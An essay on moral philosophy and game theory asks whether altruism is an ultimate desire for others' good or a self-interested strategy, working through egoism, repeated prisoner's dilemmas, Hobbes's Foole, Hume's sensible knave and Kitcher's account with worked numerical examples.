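# Altruism as a standing value or a context-dependent strategy

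## What does it mean to value another's good for its own sake?

Most moral philosophers use the word "altruism" for a motive, the desire for other people to do well even when the altruist gets nothing in return. Philosophers since Plato have disputed whether anyone has this motive or whether all kindness is ultimately self-interested. Biologists, psychologists and economists have since joined the dispute, though they often use the word to mean something different.

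Suppose Ruth and Martin each find a lost purse and return it to its owner. Ruth wants the owner to have her things back, while Martin wants the fifty-pound reward he saw advertised in a shop window. The owners are equally relieved, and anyone watching would see Ruth and Martin do the same thing.

### Ultimate and instrumental desires

Ruth and Martin differ in how they got from wanting something to standing at the door. Philosophers call this process practical reasoning, in which a desire and a belief together produce a new desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, believes that the bar on Main Street makes the best one, and so comes to want to go to Main Street. That desire combines with another belief to produce another desire, and so on until the person wants to do something they can simply do.

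Martin reasons the same way. He wants the fifty pounds and believes the owner will pay it to whoever brings the purse, so he wants to bring the purse. He wants the fifty pounds, in turn, because it will buy him a good dinner, and he wants the dinner because he will enjoy it. He can give no further reason for wanting to enjoy himself.

An instrumental desire is one a person has because she believes satisfying it will serve some further desire. An ultimate desire does not depend on any such belief; she wants the thing for its own sake. Some desires must be ultimate, because otherwise every chain of reasons would run in a circle or go on forever.

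Ruth's chain of reasons ends with the owner's good. Martin also sincerely wants the owner to have her purse back, and that desire moves him to act, but it depends on a belief about money. If they both learned that the card was a joke, Martin would lose the desire unless he had another reason for it, while Ruth's would not change. She would stop if she learned that the owner threw the purse away on purpose and never wants to see those photographs again.

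Whether a desire is ultimate is a separate question from how long it lasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a desire as a state with several typical effects. For example, a person who wants tea tends to make some, and feels the urge for it if she has to wait. A desire is standing if such tendencies persist while the person is asleep or busy, and take effect again when the occasion arises. A passer-by who sees a woman crying over her lost purse may want very much, purely for her sake, that she find it, and may have forgotten her by the next corner. His desire was ultimate but momentary. A shopkeeper who for thirty years has wanted his customers to go home content, only because contented customers come back, has a standing desire that is entirely instrumental.

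A standing concern for others is an ultimate desire for their good that persists across situations, even when something outweighs it. If Ruth is running to the hospital to see her sick father, she may leave the purse on the pavement. Her concern still shows in her reluctance as she runs past, and in her going back that evening to look for the purse. A strategic helper has no ultimate desire for others' good, and helps only when it expects helping to serve its other ends. Martin is a strategic helper, at least with strangers' purses.

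### Three senses of altruism

Psychological altruism is having an ultimate desire for another's good and at least sometimes acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the standard account among philosophers, and counts Philip Kitcher's more elaborate definition as a version of it. *Altruism across disciplines* (Clavien and Chapuisat, 2012) uses a stricter definition, under which an action is psychologically altruistic only if no self-directed motive helps to cause it. This would exclude someone who returns lost property both to make the owner happy and to get a fifty-pound reward. That is too strict for the old dispute about human nature, which is about whether an ultimate desire for someone else's good ever helps to cause what people do.

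Economists who run experiments with money usually work with a definition of behavioural altruism as conduct that benefits others at a cost to the agent, whatever the motive. Schefczyk and Peacock (2010), in *Altruism as a Thick Concept*, explain that cost here means goods, services and resources, so the pleasure Ruth feels on the way home does not offset it. Her errand counts as altruistic because it takes her an afternoon, while Martin's does not because his reward is worth more than what he gives up.

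Schefczyk and Peacock reject this definition for human action because they think it includes the wrong acts and leaves out some of the right ones. Someone who accidentally leaves a cherished book on the bus bears a cost, and the stranger who takes it home and enjoys it benefits, but nobody would call the forgetting altruistic. A man who helps someone out of a burning house, and then unexpectedly receives a reward that outweighs the risk, has borne no net cost, so the definition excludes his act even though it seems altruistic. The same is true of Ruth if the owner insists on giving her fifty pounds. Schefczyk and Peacock would instead ask what the agent aimed at and could reasonably expect. They are probably right about ordinary speech, but the behavioural notion is still useful because an observer can apply it without first working out what anyone was thinking.

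Biologists define altruism by its effects on reproductive fitness, regardless of intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, an organism behaves altruistically when it lowers its own fitness, meaning its expected number of offspring, and raises that of others. Most honeybee workers never reproduce and spend their lives rearing and defending the queen's offspring. This is extreme biological altruism, though presumably no bee has an ultimate desire for the queen's good. Conversely, a mother who wants her child to thrive for the child's sake is a psychological altruist, but keeping the child alive typically raises her own fitness, so her care is not biologically altruistic.

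The bee might seem an unfair example, since it may have no motives at all. Schmid (2010), in *Philosophical Egoism*, repeats a human example from the economist Ernst Fehr. A smoker lights a cigarette for his own pleasure, harms his own reproductive prospects, and leaves more resources for his competitors. He is a biological altruist with a purely selfish motive. As Clavien and Chapuisat insist, an evolutionary explanation of self-sacrifice therefore gives no direct insight into what the organism wants.

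### Psychological egoism and Butler's reply

Psychological egoism is the thesis that all ultimate desires are in fact self-interested, whether or not they ought to be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* names Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham as arguably the only major philosophers to endorse it explicitly. Hobbes wrote that "of all voluntary acts, the object is to every man his own good". Bentham held a narrower view, psychological hedonism, on which people ultimately want only pleasure and the avoidance of pain.

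An egoist can admit that Ruth wants the owner to have her purse but deny that this desire is ultimate. Perhaps she returned it to spare herself an evening of guilt. If so, she acted for her own benefit, as Martin did, but her motive is harder to detect because guilt would trouble her even if nobody else knew. The egoist still has more to prove, because his thesis covers every ultimate desire that anyone has, and a single ultimate desire for another person's good would refute it.

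One argument for egoism seems to settle the matter without any evidence. Whenever Ruth acts intentionally, she acts on a desire of her own. She is therefore trying to get what she wants, which means she is seeking her own satisfaction. A person who always seeks her own satisfaction is selfish. The same reasoning applies to anyone, so every intentional act is selfish.

In *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), the English clergyman Joseph Butler argued that a desire can be for another person's good even though the desire, and the pleasure of satisfying it, belong to the person who has it. If that were enough to make a desire self-love, no creature could act from anything else. People would then need new words for the difference between acts done from cool consideration of one's own advantage and acts of revenge or friendship, in which a man may knowingly ruin himself to hurt an enemy or help a friend.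 All that these acts have in common is that each gratifies some inclination of the person acting.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg (1978) argues in *Psychological Egoism* that a voluntary act comes, by definition, from the agent's own motive, but that this implies nothing about what people's motives are like. The word "satisfaction" helps to hide this because it can mean either that the thing desired has come about or that the person feels content. Feinberg observes that people often get what they wanted and feel no contentment, or feel worse than before. If Ruth pushes the purse through the letterbox and never hears about it again, her desire is still satisfied when the owner picks it up.

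The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a possible egoist reply, that getting what one wants may itself be part of one's welfare. But if satisfying any desire counts as self-interest, egoism becomes trivial. Ruth would be serving her own interest even if she died for a stranger, and she would still differ from Martin in exactly the way that started the argument. If only self-regarding desires count, egoism is a substantive claim again, but its defenders have to show that people have no other desires.

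How someone came to have a desire is a separate question from what they desire. Ruth may care about strangers because her parents praised her for it when she was small, but it doesn't follow that she wants praise now. Similarly, thirst may exist because it helped our ancestors survive and breed, yet a thirsty person wants water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz propose that an ultimate desire for another's good keeps a taint of egoism if it was acquired through reward. They still call it altruism, though of a "non-classical" sort.

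So egoism is not true by definition, but it could still be true as a matter of fact. Butler had a further argument meant to rule this out. Without a prior appetite for food, he wrote, nobody would enjoy eating it more than swallowing a stone. Pleasure therefore presupposes a desire for something other than pleasure. Feinberg applies this to a story about Abraham Lincoln, who stopped a coach to pull some piglets out of the mud and then said he had done it purely for his own peace of mind. Feinberg replies that the rescue could not have brought Lincoln peace of mind unless he already cared about the piglets for their own sake.

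That goes too far. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson that the argument shows at most that there was a desire for the food, and leaves open whether that desire was itself a means to pleasure. Lincoln may have wanted the pigs out of the mud only because the sow's squealing upset him. Analyzing the concept of pleasure can't settle which explanation is right, so the psychologist Daniel Batson and others turned to experiments.

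Schmid disputes a premise that Butler and the egoists share, that the desire behind an agent's action must be her own. He argues that only her intention must be. A woman who moves along a park bench to make room may be acting directly on the other person's wish to sit down, with no wish of her own. Sober and Wilson, like Kitcher, think this idea is mistaken. If Schmid is right, some everyday help is not motivated by any ultimate desire of the helper's own, which would not support egoism.

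### Desires that are neither selfish nor altruistic

Suppose that a third finder, Ines, returns a purse because she wants to follow the principle that one does not keep other people's property. She wants this for its own sake, not for her own benefit or the owner's. If the purse were full of money and the owner were drinking himself to death, Ruth might hesitate to return it, but Ines would hand it over.

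Many other desires might be ultimate without aiming at anyone's good. Butler mentions revenge and the love of arts, and a believer may want to obey God's commands whether or not anyone gains by it. Bernard Williams imagined a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party to take place in the cathedral. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he might arrange it in his will, in which case he can't be after the fun of watching. If anyone has an ultimate desire like these, psychological egoism is false. Psychological altruism does not follow, since there may still be nobody who ultimately desires another's good. An egoist will say that Ines, like Ruth, is really avoiding guilt, and he needs evidence in her case too.

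This makes helping harder to interpret. Proving that Ines had nothing to gain would not show that she cares about the person she helped, because a strategic helper can be unselfish. Someone who returns purses so that grateful owners will give money for the cathedral roof may want nothing for herself, but she still has no ultimate desire for the owners' good.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Ruth needs nothing from the owner of the purse, but much helping is mutual, and each side can then be tempted to take the other's help and give none. The usual model of this is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting benefits a player at the partner's expense. In each cell below, the agent's points come first and the partner's second.

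| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The points stand for whatever the players receive, such as money, food or offspring, but not for everything they care about. Only their order matters, not their exact size, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes about its own version, which uses 20, 11, 5 and 0.

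In a single round, an agent that cares only about its own points does better by defecting. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. The partner can reason the same way, so two such agents end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Cooperating in a single round is behavioural altruism. Compared with defecting, it gives the agent 2 fewer points and the partner 3 more if the partner cooperates, and the agent 1 fewer and the partner 4 more if the partner defects. The partner gains more than the agent loses in both cases, so an agent that wanted the partner's points for the partner's sake, and exactly as much as its own, would cooperate whatever it expected the partner to do.

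## When does helping pay an agent that cares only about itself?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested agent does better by defecting, but many people deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose Martin, who cares only about himself, grows apples and his neighbour Olga keeps hens. Every Friday, each leaves a closed crate on the other's doorstep. Each can cooperate by filling it with good produce or cheat by filling it with rubbish. As before, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0.

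### Meeting again

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984), in *The Problem of Cooperation*, points out that when two players may meet again, what one does now can influence what the other does later. Later points count for less than present ones, because people care less about what they have to wait for and because one of the neighbours may move away or die. Axelrod combines both reasons in one number, *w*, the weight of the next round relative to the current one. If Martin does not mind waiting, and each Friday there is a 90 per cent chance of another round, then *w* is 0.9. One point every week is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, and three points every week are worth 30.

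Suppose Olga sends good eggs until Martin cheats her once, and then never trusts him again. As long as he cooperates he gets 3 points a week. If he cheats he gets 5 points this week and 1 point in every later week, since he has no reason to send good apples to someone who will only ever send him rubbish. Cooperating is at least as good for him when

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, reach the same figure by comparing the gain with the loss. Cheating gains Martin 2 points now and loses him 2 points every week after that, so he has to care about next week at least half as much as this one. If cheating in any week earned him 10 points instead of 5, *w* would have to be at least 7/9.

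Olga might instead play tit for tat, a more forgiving strategy in which she starts with a good crate and then does whatever Martin did the week before. He could then cheat every other week and get 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With a weight of 0.5, that is worth about 6.7 points, against 6 for steady cooperation, so tit for tat would not keep him honest. For that, the weight has to be at least (5 − 3)/(3 − 0), or two-thirds. At 0.9 he has no reason to cheat, because steady cooperation brings him 30 points, cheating every other week 26.3, and cheating every week 14.

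A high weight makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If Olga sends rubbish whatever Martin does, his best reply is to send rubbish too. If each expects rubbish from the other, neither gains by changing alone. Axelrod proves that when the weight is high enough, no strategy is best against every partner.

Cooperation of this kind doesn't require goodwill. Axelrod describes how front-line soldiers in the First World War often defied their high commands by not shooting to kill, as long as the men opposite did the same. The same small units faced each other for long periods, so each side could expect retaliation if it attacked. Axelrod cites the sociologist Tony Ashworth's estimate that this happened in about a third of all trench tours by British divisions.

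### A single large temptation

Suppose the weight is 0.9 and Martin has sent good apples every Friday for ten years. One Friday a buyer offers him far more than usual for the crate he was about to leave for Olga. If he refuses, he can expect 3 points this week and 27 from later weeks, for a total of 30. If he accepts and leaves her rubbish, he gets the value of the deal plus 9 points (0.9 × 10) from later weeks, when neither trusts the other. He therefore cheats if the deal is worth more than 21 points to him.

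Olga could not have predicted this from Martin's record, because the ordinary temptation of 5 points was always far below 21. Martin still decides by comparing the same two totals he compares every week, but this week the total for cheating is higher. The calculation assumes that neither of them expected the offer or expects another. If Olga knew that such offers came every few years, she would expect him to cheat her eventually and would have less reason to cooperate from the start.

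For other weights the limit is (3 − *w*)/(1 − *w*), which is 5 points at a weight of 0.5, 11 at 0.8 and 201 at 0.99. In a more lasting relationship, it takes a larger temptation to make Martin cheat, but at any weight below 1 a large enough temptation will do it. The weight can also fall. If Olga will probably move away soon, and the weight drops to 0.4, the ordinary 5 points are enough to make him cheat.

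### A known last round

Now suppose the two neighbours agree to exchange crates for exactly a hundred weeks, and neither minds waiting. In week 100, Martin and Olga have no later week to worry about, so both cheat. Both can work this out in advance, so in week 99 neither has any future cooperation to protect, and they cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to week 98, and so on back to the first week. They end up with 100 points each, when they could have had 300 each by cooperating.

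Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, find this result disturbing because players in experiments often cooperate for some time and earn more than the theory predicts. They show that a small doubt about one of the players can change the result. Suppose Olga thinks there is one chance in ten that Martin is a committed reciprocator, who can only play tit for tat. She could send good eggs until he first cheats her, and rubbish from then on. Compared with a hundred weeks of mutual cheating, she gains about 2 points a week if he is committed and loses at most 1 point in total if he is not, so the plan is a good bet even at one chance in ten.

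Martin is not committed, but he benefits from behaving as if he were. If he cheats while Olga is still cooperating, she learns that he isn't committed, and the reasoning about the last week applies from then on. He would gain a few points that Friday and lose all future cooperation. So he plays tit for tat until the end is near. Kreps and colleagues prove that there is a limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects. The limit depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt, and does not grow with the length of the game. With the points used here and a chance of one in ten, their formula implies that Martin reciprocates as long as more than 62 weeks remain, which means the first 38 weeks of a 100-week game or the first 938 of a 1,000-week game. They acknowledge that the bound is loose, so he might keep reciprocating for much longer.

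In another version of the model, the two still cooperate even though Olga knows that Martin is calculating, because he is not sure that she knows. He keeps acting as a reciprocator in the hope of deceiving her, and she pretends to be deceived because she benefits too.

Kreps and colleagues also consider a case where each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys cooperating with someone who cooperates back. This too can support cooperation until the last few rounds, but less reliably. Both players must believe this, and even then they may cheat from start to finish if each expects the other to. In these models, selfish players cooperate because one of them might not be an ordinary selfish player.

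Uncertainty about the length of the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model directly in an experiment and judged that it predicted behaviour well.

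It is less clear why there should be any committed reciprocators to imitate. Guttman, in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, tries to explain their presence with an evolutionary model that also contains calculating players. But in the simulations in Nachbar's *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989), players eventually exploit cooperation until it disappears, though some of it can flourish for long periods first. None of these results changes what happens in the last week, when Martin cheats whatever Olga believes about him.

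### Reputation, punishment and the choice of partners

So far Martin has had only Olga's reaction to think about, but the baker may be watching too. Biologists call it indirect reciprocity when a third party, rather than the person helped, returns the favour. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) simulated it in a population whose members meet in random pairs. One of the pair can give up something to give the other a larger benefit. Helping raises the helper's public score by one and refusing lowers it by one, on a scale from −5 to 5. Each player helps only people whose score reaches a certain threshold. Helping a stranger who will never return the favour can then benefit the helper, because the next person he meets will use his score to decide whether to help him.

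Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, found a problem with this. Martin's score goes up by the same amount whoever he helps, so if he cares only about himself, he should ignore the other person's score. He should help anyone when his own score is too low and nobody when it is high enough. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody refuses to help someone for having a low score, so there is no reason to want a high one. Leimar and Hammerstein prefer a rule that the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986. Under that rule, refusing to help someone in bad standing does not damage one's own standing, so Martin's threat to refuse a known cheat becomes believable.

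A threat of punishment can keep Martin honest even in a single encounter. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that agreements need a power strong enough to enforce them "by the terror of some punishment, greater than the benefit they expect". If Martin is certain to be caught, a penalty of more than 2 points will stop him from cheating Olga in a one-off exchange. If he expects to get away with it three times out of four, the penalty has to be more than 8 points. Punishing him usually takes effort or carries some risk, so a self-interested neighbour would rather leave it to somebody else. A paid constable has a reason to do it, but the neighbours then have to agree to pay him.

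Olga may also be able to take her eggs elsewhere. Axelrod's basic model leaves this out, since neither player can leave the other. If there are several orchards nearby, Martin has to compete for partners, and people he has never met may refuse to trade with him if he has a reputation for cheating. But being able to leave can also help a cheat. If Martin can move to the next village before news of his cheating gets there, he can cheat in one place after another and lose very little.

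### Where the helping stops

In *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham name two things that cooperation between self-interested players requires. The players must find out soon enough how others have behaved, and the future must matter enough to them. Martin's reasons for helping therefore run out in cases like these:

- He is dealing with someone for the last time. Olga emigrates tomorrow, and nobody she knows will hear what was in the final crate.
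- Nobody can see what he does. He finds a purse full of cash in an empty lane at night, and there is no reward for returning it.
- The person who needs help can neither repay him nor punish him. She may be dying, or too confused to remember him.
- The temptation is unusually large, like the offer worth more than 21 points.

Martin often helps even when one reason to do so is missing. A last crate still matters to him if the baker will hear about it, and a confused old woman may have grateful relatives. Even someone who cannot retaliate may be worth treating well. Axelrod observes that exploiting such a partner may bankrupt her and end a profitable relationship. Martin leaves the woman without help only if the relatives, the onlookers and the law give him no reason to act, or if he has something more valuable to do. There are fewer cases like this than the list might suggest, but in them an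 agent with no ultimate desire for anyone else's good has no other motive to help.

### Hobbes's Foole

A strategic helper might regard these exceptions as a strength of his policy. In the same chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes gives this view to a character he calls the Foole. The Foole accepts that breaking an agreement counts as injustice. But he thinks everyone has to look after his own preservation and contentment, so he sees nothing unreasonable in breaking an agreement when doing so benefits him. His chief example is a man who can gain a kingdom by injustice and will then be too powerful for anyone to hurt.

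Hobbes's reply covers only agreements that the other side has already kept or that some power can enforce. Olga has already left the eggs on Martin's doorstep, and Martin has to decide whether to send the apples. Hobbes first argues that a man acts foolishly if he does something that, as far as he can foresee, tends to his own destruction, even if luck saves him. He then argues that nobody can survive without allies. A man who breaks his agreements shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, so others will accept him only by mistake, which he cannot reasonably count on. Rebellion is unreasonable for much the same reason, since the rebel cannot expect to succeed, and if he does, he teaches others to rebel against him.

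This is a strong reply if cheating is easy to discover and exile means death. Martin's position is less extreme. Suppose the weight is 0.9 and apples sometimes rot on the way, so Olga cannot always tell cheating from bad luck. If Martin sends rubbish and she blames the weather, he gets 5 points this week and can expect another 27 from continued cooperation, for a total of 32. If she finds out, his total is 14. If he is honest, it is 30. Cheating therefore earns him more on average if the chance of discovery is below one in nine. If cheating brought him 12 points this week instead of 5, it would earn him more if the chance were below one in two.

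Hobbes would say that Martin should not trust his own estimate. That is good advice for small temptations, since a successful fraud gains Martin only 2 points compared with honesty, while a discovered one loses him 16. A slight mistake about the odds would make cheating a bad bet, and people tend to underestimate the risks of getting what they want. But other people's errors are sometimes predictable. If Martin knows that Olga never looks at the bottom of the crate, he can reasonably expect her not to look this week.

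### Hume's sensible knave

David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), describes a "sensible knave" who knows that he benefits from society and that society could not survive without respect for property. The knave also sees that one dishonest act may add a great deal to his fortune without doing considerable damage to the social order. He accepts that honesty is generally the best policy, but thinks it wisest to take advantage of all the exceptions. Hume believes that virtues other than justice nearly always serve the interests of those who have them. He allows that justice may be an exception, because a man "may often seem to be a loser by his integrity".

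The knave can answer the common objection that nobody could get away with general dishonesty, because he doesn't plan to be dishonest in general. He also doesn't want others to follow his example, since he would be worse off if everyone cheated whenever it benefited them. But his own secret fraud won't make everyone cheat, so the harm of universal cheating gives him no reason to stop.

Hume admits that it would be hard to find an answer that satisfies a man who thinks the knave's reasoning needs one. But he warns that knaves plan to cheat in moderation and in secret, then give in to a tempting opportunity and lose their reputation for good. This is close to Hobbes's point about error, though the mistake here is one of self-control. A man who often looks for chances to cheat may become worse at telling a safe chance from an attractive one.

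Hume says that honest people often have the satisfaction of seeing knaves caught, but they see only the knaves who failed. A successful knave looks like an honest man, so public disgraces give a poor estimate of how often cheating benefits the cheater. Even if most knaves overestimate themselves, that is a reason to cheat more cautiously. Martin could cheat only when the gain is large and the risk plainly small. If he were a better judge of people than most, he would find more opportunities that met both conditions.

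Some exceptions take little judgement to recognise. Suppose an old man with no relatives gives Martin some money on his deathbed, asks him to hand it to a stranger who knows nothing about it, and dies. Nobody else was in the room. Martin might still worry about a hidden letter, but if the sum is large enough and a letter unlikely enough, he does better by keeping the money. The argument from error implies that such cases are rarer, but it doesn't rule them out. David Gauthier later tried to answer the Foole by asking which dispositions benefit a person, instead of which acts do.

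Hume also argues that knaves who are never caught have given up peace of mind and the satisfaction of reviewing their own conduct in exchange for "worthless toys and gewgaws". That loss matters to anyone who would hate to think of himself as a thief, but not to someone whose heart, as Hume puts it, does not rebel against the knave's maxims. Martin, for example, can spend the old man's money without discomfort.

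## When both agents help, what separates strategy from concern?

Ruth returned a purse for the owner's sake and Martin returned one for the reward, but an onlooker could not have seen the difference. In *Varieties of Altruism*, Philip Kitcher (2010) makes the general point that people who merely behave altruistically look, from the outside, like people who really have other-directed desires. To tell them apart, an observer has to find out where the desire to help came from, or what each would have done in other circumstances.

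### Where the desire comes from

Kitcher compares what a person wants when her choice affects somebody else with what she would want if it didn't. For any situation of the first sort he imagines a solitary counterpart, which is the same except that nothing she does there has consequences for others, as far as she can tell. The desires she would have in it are her solitary desires. She acts as a psychological altruist towards another person if four conditions hold:

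1. She acts on a different desire from the one she would have acted on in the solitary counterpart.
2. Her actual desire fits what she thinks the other person wants better than the solitary one would have.
3. She has it because she perceives what the other person wants.
4. She does not have it because she expects the action to serve her solitary desires.

Kitcher's example is a pizza. Suppose Ruth comes home hungry and finds one in the kitchen. Say a whole pizza is worth 10 points to her and half is worth 7, because the first slices matter most. If she is alone, she eats it all. But then her flatmate Tom comes in, just as hungry, and the pizza is worth as much to him. If Ruth averages his points and her own, keeping the pizza or giving it all to Tom comes to 5, while sharing it equally comes to 7. So she wants to share, and she wants to because she can see that Tom is hungry.

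Ruth may care about Tom and still keep the whole pizza. If she gives his points only a fifth of the weight and her own the rest, sharing comes to 7 and keeping everything comes to 8, so she eats it all. She starts to share when the weight on his points reaches three-tenths.

Now suppose Martin is in the kitchen, and Tom is about to decide who gets the larger bedroom. Martin values Tom's gratitude at 4 points, so sharing the pizza comes to 11 and keeping it to 10. He too wants something he would not have wanted alone, and it suits Tom better. He wants it because he has noticed that Tom is hungry, and Tom would not be grateful if he had just eaten. Martin therefore meets the first three conditions. He fails only the fourth, because he wants to share in order to get a bedroom he would want anyway.

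Solitary desires need not be selfish. Someone who returns purses to raise money for the cathedral roof would want the roof mended even if nothing she did affected anyone else, so her helpfulness fails the fourth condition for the same reason as Martin's. Ines, who returns purses on principle, fails the third condition because she would hand the purse over without considering what its owner wanted.

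These conditions refer to what the other person wants, which may be bad for him. A woman who refuses to buy her alcoholic brother a bottle of gin is not doing what he wants, though she may be acting entirely for his sake. To cover her case, the definition has to refer to his good instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* does this, and adds that only the benefactor needs to think of the act as good for the recipient. A child may take tennis lessons purely for fun, without ever thinking of them as good for him, while his instructor teaches him because they are.

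The fourth condition also doesn't specify how far back to look for the expectation of gain. Someone might set out to become a caring person because caring people do well, and then really care. When she shares her pizza, she isn't thinking of any advantage, though she became someone who shares because she expected to gain from it.

### Concern with limits

Kitcher gives each person an altruism profile with five dimensions, rather than classing people as altruists or non-altruists. Intensity is how far a person's desires shift towards someone else's, which in the kitchen example was the weight on Tom's points. Range is the set of people she responds to in this way, and scope is the set of situations in which she does so. Discernment is her ability to notice that her actions affect others, and empathetic skill is her ability to work out what they want.

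People with real concern for others can still fail to help in some situations where another altruist would. A father may care as much about his daughter's good as his own but give a stranger's almost no weight. A nurse may look after her patients tenderly and then drive a hard bargain with one of them over a second-hand car. A man who is fond of the family downstairs may play the trumpet at midnight, not knowing how thin the floor is, and his friend may bring whisky to somebody who has just given up drinking.

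Martin also helps only some of the time, so helping only sometimes is poor evidence of strategy. Asking which facts the help varies with is more useful. Suppose Ruth and Martin have each just found a purse, and one thing changes before they set off.

| What changes | Ruth | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| The owner withdraws the reward | Still goes | Keeps the purse or leaves it where it was |
| The owner no longer wants the purse, but the reward stands | Doesn't bother | Still goes |
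| A neighbour offers to take it round | Lets him | Wants to get there first |
| The purse turns out to hold the only photographs of the owner's brother | Tries harder | Tries harder only if the reward is likely to rise |

Ruth's conduct depends on what happens to the owner, and Martin's depends on what happens to the fifty pounds. The neighbour's offer makes this especially clear, because Ruth wants the owner to have her purse and doesn't mind who brings it, whereas Martin gets nothing if somebody else brings it.

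In ordinary life these facts tend to change together. The owner who misses her purse most will probably pay the most to get it back, so Martin also notices how upset she is, because it helps him predict what she will pay. A range that covers only a person's friends causes the same difficulty, since friends are the people most likely to return a favour. The difference may appear only when need and return stop changing together. If a friend has a stroke, he needs more help and can give none back. Someone who cares about him then has more reason to visit, while a strategic helper has less, unless the strategic helper hopes to impress the family.

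### Selfish-looking altruists and generous-looking egoists

Without a change of that kind, an observer can easily mistake either agent for the other. Suppose Nora stands in for Martin for one Friday, exchanging her apples for Olga's eggs. She values Olga's points for Olga's sake, though less than her own. She multiplies her own points by θ and Olga's by 1 − θ, and chooses the crate with the higher total. Nora's θ is 0.7, whereas a θ of 1 would make her purely selfish and 0.5 would make her count both sets of points equally.

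| | Olga sends good eggs | Olga sends rubbish |
|---|---|---|
| **Nora sends good apples** | 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 = 3 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 |
| **Nora sends rubbish** | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1 |

Nora cheats if she expects good eggs from Olga and sends good apples if she expects rubbish, though most people would do the opposite. When Olga cooperates, Nora would lose 2 points by cooperating and Olga would gain 3. Nora cares only a little about Olga, so her own loss matters more to her (2 × 0.7 is more than 3 × 0.3). When Olga cheats, Nora would lose only 1 point by cooperating and Olga would gain 4, so Olga's gain matters more to her (4 × 0.3 is more than 1 × 0.7).

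An agent with a θ below 0.6 always cooperates, one with a θ between 0.6 and 0.8 behaves like Nora, and one with a θ above 0.8 always cheats. A person with a θ of 0.9 has an ultimate desire for Olga's good but acts in this game exactly as a selfish person would. Martin has sent Olga good apples every week for ten years because he expected to meet her again. Someone who saw Nora's one Friday and Martin's five hundred would almost certainly mistake Martin for the altruist.

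The model is crude because in it Nora cares only about how many points she and Olga each end up with, whereas many people would also hate to betray someone who had trusted them. Adding that feeling would make her behave more as people expect an altruist to, but it would be a separate motive from caring how well Olga does.

Concern can also lead to conduct that looks hostile. If Nora kept sending good apples in return for rubbish, Olga could collect 5 points a week indefinitely. Suppose Olga also trades with an old man who can't do without his eggs. Nora might send Olga rubbish for a few weeks, for the old man's sake, to teach her that she loses by cheating. Or suppose a woman takes the best-paid job she can find, haggles over every bill, refuses to lend money to her friends and saves for twenty years to build a clinic in her home town. If she dies before it is built and has told no one about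 it, her neighbours will remember her as a miser.

Anger can produce public benefits. Schefczyk and Peacock note that economists who study people who pay to punish cheats count the punishment as behavioural altruism, but suggest that it stems from anger or a wish for revenge. Schefczyk and Peacock also describe a woman who buys tickets for a national lottery whose proceeds go to charity. She knows that she will probably lose her money and that a charity will probably get it. But she could give to the charity directly if she wanted to help it, and she would be delighted to win far more than she had put in. Both facts suggest that she is after the prize.

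An agent may also act both generously and greedily while caring about neither itself nor anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a student of literature who thinks James Joyce's *Ulysses* is one of the greatest achievements of the human mind and wants it always to have readers who understand it. He is devoted to the book, not to the readers' well-being. Suppose he gives free lessons to anyone who will read it, sits up all night with a struggling pupil, and then cheats a rival department out of its funds to pay for another teacher. The lessons look kind and the fraud looks greedy, but he does both so that the novel will keep having readers. He would count it as a loss if his pupil gave up Joyce for chemistry, even if the pupil became much happier.

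### If helping stopped paying

An obvious way to separate the agents is to ask whether each would still help if helping no longer left them better off. Ruth would, at least when the errand takes only an afternoon, but Martin would not. The question is useful but ambiguous, because either the reward could disappear or the burden could grow, and an altruist may respond differently to the two.

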